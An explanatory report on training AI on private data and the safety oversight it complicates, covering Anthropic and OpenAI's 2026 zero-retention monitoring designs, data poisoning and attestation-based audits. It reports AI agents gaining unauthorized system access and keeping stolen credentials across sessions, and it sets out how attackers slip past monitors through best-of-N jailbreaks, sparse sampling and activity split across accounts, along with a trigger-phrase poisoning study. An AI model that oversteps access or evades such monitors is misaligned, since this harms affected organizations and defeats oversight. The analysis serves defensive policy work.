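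Competition law applies when rivals contribute to the same model. Companies that exchange current prices, costs or plans risk breaking antitrust rules, even if they do it through software. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents using private data from competing landlords. A settlement the department proposed in 2025 would let RealPage train models only on private data at least 12 months old. Federated learning would hide each landlord's figures from the others, but the shared model could still push their rents up together. Pooling older data, or data on subjects unrelated to pricing, such as fraud or molecules, is much safer.

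### What privacy technology changes

*AI and federated learning*, written by the law firm Hogan Lovells for drug developers, lists several legal benefits of the method: fewer records change hands, less data crosses borders, there is no central store for hackers to breach, and a patient's withdrawal of consent affects only the local site. The last benefit applies to the records but not to the shared model, which keeps whatever it has already learned from them.

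| Legal barrier | Effect of privacy technology |
|---|---|
| Copying raw records to the developer or across borders | Federated learning removes it, if the updates reveal nobody |
| Staff at the developer or a cloud company reading records | Enclaves largely remove it, apart from attacks on the hardware |
| US limits on banks disclosing customer data | Lowered, and perhaps removed for training inside the bank |
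| Showing that a finished model is anonymous | Differential privacy lowers it, at a cost in quality |
| Weighing a developer's interests against people's rights | Lowered, since safeguards count in the developer's favor |
| HIPAA's Expert Determination | Lowered, if the expert accepts the controls |
| Keeping trade secrets secret | Lowered by enclaves, but a model that memorizes can still leak them |
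| Finding a legal basis for the training | Untouched |
| The EU's ban on using health data without an exception | Untouched |
| Telling people who will receive their data | Mostly untouched after the SRB ruling |
| Contracts that limit what a company may use files for | Untouched |
| Rivals coordinating through a shared model | Untouched |

Legislators can remove some of the barriers that privacy technology doesn't, as the European Health Data Space will for medical research from 2029. A developer that doesn't want to wait could start with records to which few of these barriers apply, such as a manufacturer's designs, test results and maintenance logs. These contain little about individuals, and the manufacturer can itself give permission to use them.

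## What private data would mean for safety oversight

If a manufacturer lets a developer train on its designs inside an enclave, neither the developer's engineers nor the people who check training data for sabotage and dangerous material can read them. No developer is known to have run into this problem with a frontier model. But Anthropic and OpenAI faced a version of it in 2026, when they had to decide how to monitor customers who didn't want their prompts stored.

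### Why monitoring needs a memory

Safety filters usually check one exchange at a time, so they can miss misuse spread across several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. The company's own security staff could have asked either question.

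One such exchange is too weak a signal to act on. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and attackers are three times as likely as other users to ask a certain kind of question. If each question counts as separate evidence, then after $n$ of them the odds that the user is an attacker are

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times 3^{n}$$

The probability is about 0.03% after one question and about 86% after ten. A company that acted after one question would mostly block innocent people. A filter that evaluates each question separately stays at about 0.03%, no matter how many questions a person asks.

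Attackers also use repetition to get past the filters themselves. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each has a 1% chance, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts will succeed. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists this threat, along with state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, as a reason for keeping records.

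AI agents add to the problem because they work for long periods and can go wrong without any malicious user. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. In September it described an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

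Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out that no system can detect behavior over time without retaining some information. He told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much of the original content they need beyond the warning signals. In his view, Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI is satisfied with holding the alert and leaving the case with the customer.

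### The retention dispute of 2026

Many business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it stopped offering this for its most capable models and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

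By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored data. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic says the rule had nothing to do with training, and that it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, an independent tester that measures AI models with secret puzzles, also refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5, because the data retention rule would have exposed the puzzles to Anthropic. The rule was meant to make the model safer, but it also made the model harder for outsiders to test. Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular. Its August risk report acknowledged "real risks to our business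 success" but called retention essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests.

OpenAI took the opposite position on August 19 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), promising eligible business customers that it would keep offering zero retention for its best models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across exchanges without letting OpenAI's staff read them. On September 1, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks.

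Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors with zero retention for their own internal work. Anthropic's *Covered Models* specifies that its real-time filters still check this traffic and that it can withdraw the arrangement. But Anthropic went without stored records of this traffic for some months, a few weeks after calling such records essential. Either it judged the risk from vetted companies to be small, or it needed their business.

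The announcements didn't settle the matter. On September 14, The Information reported that Nvidia, Palantir and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had started demanding new guarantees, or reducing or ending their use of advanced models. Reuters reported more cautiously, in *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026), that the companies "could restrict or cease" their use. Palantir reportedly persuaded Anthropic to promise it "irrevocable" zero retention for all models, and some firms moved their most sensitive work to their own models, according to TMTPost's *英伟达、Palantir等据报限制使用OpenAI和Anthropic最先进AI模型*.

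These companies mainly feared that the developers would learn from their intellectual property, the same fear Buckmaster raised over the Navier–Stokes proof. Safety monitoring doesn't require training on anyone's data. But customers can't see what a developer does with stored records, so a promise not to train on them is easier to believe if the developer never has them.

### How the two monitoring systems work

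Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards adds a second layer to the filters that check each request:

1. Prompts and answers go into storage that the customer controls, in its own cloud account. Once the transfer is complete, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.
2. The customer encrypts the records with its own keys and sets the rules on who may open them.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords.
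4. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. It contains no prompts or answers, so the team looks up the conversations in its own storage.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing usually stores less. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of OpenAI's technical guide, describes these steps:

1. A filter refers an exchange for closer attention, or a sampling policy selects it.
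2. The system encrypts the exchange and writes it to the customer's own storage, where it expires after 30 days. The customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the location.
3. Automated systems examine related exchanges together.
4. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any alert. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can appeal and may choose to share the conversations as evidence.

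| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content in storage | Prompts and answers | Prompts and answers | Exchanges that a filter refers or sampling selects |
| Location | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer's cloud account | The customer's cloud account |
| Encryption keys | Anthropic's, unless the customer adds its own | The customer's, if it chooses | OpenAI's key can't open records alone if the customer adds its own |
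| Developer's staff | Approved reviewers can read flagged content | No access to content | No access, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse |
| Review of a flag | Anthropic | The customer | The customer investigates and OpenAI decides on enforcement |

OpenAI also has a version for customers who don't want to run the storage themselves. The encrypted records stay on OpenAI's servers, and its staff don't review them unless the law requires it.

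Storing only some exchanges protects privacy better but could miss the attacks the system is meant to catch, in which each step looks harmless. If an attacker spreads ten innocent-looking questions over a month, no filter refers any of them, and the sampling policy selects 5% of traffic, the chance that the system stores at least two of the ten, the minimum needed to see a pattern, is about 9%. OpenAI could reduce this problem by having filters refer exchanges that are only faintly suspicious.

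Anthropic's design has a different weakness, because it relies on the customer to respond to a flag. That works well when a thief has stolen an employee's password or an agent has gone beyond its instructions, since the customer wants to know. A flag is useless if the customer is the attacker, such as a front company preparing a cyberattack. OpenAI at least learns the category and severity of the alert and can close the account. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement whether it also learns of a flag, or what it does if a customer ignores one. Under older zero-retention agreements, it does keep the results of its safety filters to enforce its rules.

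Attackers can also spread their work across several customers' accounts. Anthropic originally argued that it needed to retain data to compare activity "across time and accounts". That comparison is harder when each company's records are stored separately under separate keys. Amazon and Google run the safeguards themselves for customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, so an attacker who used both would leave part of the evidence with each.

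### Where monitoring stands in December 2026

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in phases on September 22. Anthropic's system entered public beta in November, and Anthropic expects to add Microsoft's cloud service soon. Neither system is for consumers. Personal ChatGPT and Claude accounts have no zero-retention option, so their chats remain available for monitoring.

If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe harm, it can also withdraw its promise of zero retention for a model by notifying the customer in writing. Its staff may then store and read that customer's flagged content. This probably makes the system safer, but the customer's privacy then depends on OpenAI's judgment.

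In early September, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objected that a company's staff may be unable to see data that its software can still read, because some program has to decrypt the conversations to look for patterns in them. OpenAI has since published a white paper and a technical guide, which answer some of the questions about storage and keys. The harder questions were how each company defines unsafe activity, whether independent auditors will check the designs, and whether a court could obtain records in a customer's storage through a suit against the developer. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, though the order didn't affect zero-retention customers because OpenAI had no logs of theirs.

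Enclaves could close part of the gap. If the monitoring program ran inside one, a customer could use attestation to confirm that the program sends out only a category and a severity. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards "without making routine human access the default". He lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems.

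A safety team that discovers a new kind of attack wants to update its detector within hours. Every change alters the program's hash, so a careful customer would want to inspect the new version before letting it read anything. That inspection might take a bank weeks. But if customers approve every update automatically, attestation gives them little more assurance than the developer's word would.

Customers also become responsible for investigating alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a regulated firm now has to have staff to review them. Large banks already have teams for this, but a small clinic probably doesn't, so its alerts could go unread.

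### Checking training data that nobody can read

Monitoring private prompts is easier than checking private training data. A developer can suspend a customer who misuses a model, but can't easily remove what a model has learned.

Anthropic wants to keep comprehensive, central records of its critical AI development by January 2027 and have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. A training set that nobody at the company could open would make those records incomplete.

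Poisoning is the most direct threat. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in the training data of language models. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size they tested produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text.

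The 2025 result suggests that an attacker may not need to control a fixed share of the training data, so pooling many owners' archives may not protect against a bad one. If 1,000 companies each contributed a million documents, an attacker who slipped 250 into one archive would control one document in 4 million, and that could still be enough for the attack to work. But the models tested were much smaller than frontier ones, and gibberish is an easy behavior to teach. Nobody has shown that so few documents could make a frontier model write insecure code on command and keep doing so after post-training.

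Some private archives are harder to poison than the web. Anyone can publish 250 web pages, but an outsider would have to break into a hospital to alter its notes. A company's email archive is more exposed because it contains whatever strangers have sent, so an attacker could send it 250 emails. The developer would normally look for poisoned documents by searching the data, studying odd clusters of documents and reading samples. With an enclave or federated learning, the developer has to decide in advance what a program should look for.

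Differential privacy sounds like a defense, but its formal protection disappears when the attacker controls many records. At an epsilon of 2 for each document, the bound on what 250 documents can do is

$$e^{250\times 2}=e^{500}$$

which has more than 200 digits. A developer could protect each company as a single unit instead, but with only 50 companies the noise would drown out most of what the model could learn from them.

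FlexOlmo's design is more promising here because each owner's data trains a separate module. If a test revealed a backdoor, the developer could remove the modules one at a time to find the one responsible, then delete it. But detecting a backdoor is hard when only the attacker knows the trigger.

Hazardous material is a different problem because the data's owner may have no bad intent. Some developers filter pretraining text to remove information that would help people make biological or chemical weapons. A drug company's archive could contain much more specific information, such as failed compounds that turned out to be highly toxic. The developer could run its filter inside the enclave to discard suspicious documents, but filters make mistakes, and someone has to read a sample of the documents to find them.

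Some biosecurity researchers have proposed restricting access to the small part of biological data that would most help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, such as measurements of how particular mutations affect a virus's ability to spread. Enclaves would be a good way to enforce this, because approved scientists could analyze the data without copying it. But if a developer trained a general model on the restricted data inside an enclave, the model would give its users some of the same knowledge. The restrictions would therefore have to cover models trained on the data as well as the data itself.

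OpenAI scans images and files that customers submit, and if it detects possible child sexual abuse images, it keeps them for manual review even under zero retention. US law requires it to report apparent abuse. A training program in an enclave would need a similar exception to the rule that only the weights may leave, because otherwise no one could confirm and report a crime. Other unlawful material is harder for software to recognize. For example, a stolen customer list looks much like a legitimate one.

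Training could use the same division of work that Anthropic adopted for monitoring. The developer would supply a screening program to run inside the enclave, and the owner's staff would review whatever it flagged. This would catch accidents, such as a folder of patient records in an engineering archive. It would do little against an owner who poisoned the data on purpose, because that owner would be reviewing its own work. To guard against that, the developer would need an independent reviewer whom both sides trusted, or a contract that let the developer's staff read flagged documents in defined emergencies, as OpenAI's terms do for prompts.

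### Disclosure and tracing

Developers have to publish some information about their training data, and privacy technology would make it harder for them to vouch for that information. The EU requires a training summary, and California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their datasets. The description covers the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when it was collected, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted works.

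Neither law depends on how the developer got access, so training in an enclave wouldn't exempt the developer. But a developer that has never read an archive can only repeat the owner's description of it. If a logistics company described its files as shipping records but they also included drivers' medical certificates, the developer's answer about personal information would be wrong, and the developer might never know.

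The enclave could also produce better information about training data than developers give now. Before training, a program could count the documents, find the earliest and latest dates, and estimate how many contain names or health details. The hardware could sign the result together with a hash of the dataset. Regulators would then have a description that neither the owner nor the developer had written by hand.

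Private data would probably interfere more with tracing a capability to its source. Suppose a new model turns out to be unexpectedly good at designing toxins. Its developer would want to search the training data for the cause, to decide what to filter next time. If the relevant documents had gone through an enclave, the developer would need the owner's permission to run a new search, and the owner might have deleted them. In federated learning with ten data owners, all ten would have to agree. Methods for tracing an answer to particular training examples are unreliable even when the developer has all the data.

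Separate modules help again, because the developer could remove one owner's module and repeat the toxin test. If the score fell, that would suggest the owner's data had raised it. This works only for knowledge that stays in the modules.

Signed records could at least settle some narrower disputes. If the training program stored a hash of every document it used, a researcher who suspected a developer of training on an unpublished draft could hash the draft and look for a match. A match would be strong evidence that the developer had used the draft, but the lack of one would prove less, because removing a name or changing a comma changes the hash, and developers often clean or rewrite text before training on it.

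### Letting outsiders test models on private data

Privacy technology can also help outsiders learn more about a model. For example, MLCommons' MedPerf does federated evaluation by running developers' models on hospitals' own records and returning only the scores.

Testing a model on private data can reveal failures that a public test would miss. A developer may have trained on the public test questions, knowingly or not, but can't have trained on patient records it never had. Testing at many sites also shows where a model fails. If a diagnostic model scores 0.90 at each of nine hospitals and 0.60 at a tenth that serves a different population, the average of 0.87 hides the poor result, while the separate scores give the tenth hospital a reason not to use the model.

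The same arrangement would suit the ARC Prize Foundation. It could encrypt its secret questions, send them to an enclave that held the model, and receive the answers without the developer seeing the questions or the answers.

Scores alone are a poor basis for judging safety. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model deceives people or cheats on its tasks has to read what it wrote, and often to ask follow-up questions. Evaluators can do this with tests they wrote themselves, but when a test uses a hospital's notes, the model's answers may repeat details about patients, so the evaluator would have to work inside the hospital or accept a summary. Developers can also adjust a model until its score on a repeated test rises, so data owners need to limit how often they run it.

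### Proving what a developer ran

An outside test is informative only if the developer releases the model that the evaluator tested. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether its production systems' answers come from a specific set of weights. In October 2026 it reported that it now signs all its internal token traffic, and that the signing had already caught one harmless and extremely rare fault.

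Anthropic says there are several ways to get this assurance. One general approach is to rerun the prompts from a random sample of answers through the approved weights on a separate machine, and check that each token in the original answers is one the model was likely to choose. If 1% of answers came from a different model and the check always detected them, checking 500 answers would catch at least one 99% of the time.

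Attestation could extend this back to training. A signed report could link the hashes of the training program, each dataset and the finished weights. If the program included a filter for weapons information, the report would show that the filter was part of the code that ran. An auditor could then trace a model from its training data to the answers customers receive without reading the data or taking the weights. Regulators have nothing comparable now and rely largely on what developers tell them.

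This kind of evidence would cover only the training done in enclaves. A developer could run an attested program on approved data and then fine-tune the model elsewhere on other data. The new weights would have a different hash, so an auditor could tell that the released model didn't match the report, but not what had changed it. To prove that a model had never trained on certain data, a developer would need signed records for every stage that shaped the weights, and no known protected training run comes close to that scale.

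Hardware attacks also matter more for audits than for keeping data private. A hospital that relies on an enclave worries that someone at the data center might tamper with the server. But a company being audited owns the server and may have a strong motive to tamper with it. Attacks such as TEE.fail, which exposed the keys that sign attestation reports, would let the company forge the evidence. An auditor could send people to inspect the machines or require the company to train in another company's data center, though frontier developers are unlikely to accept the latter for their largest runs.

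Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. Evaluators with that access could check servers for signs of tampering and compare the signed reports with the company's internal records. They still couldn't read a hospital's or manufacturer's files inside an enclave unless the owner agreed before training began.
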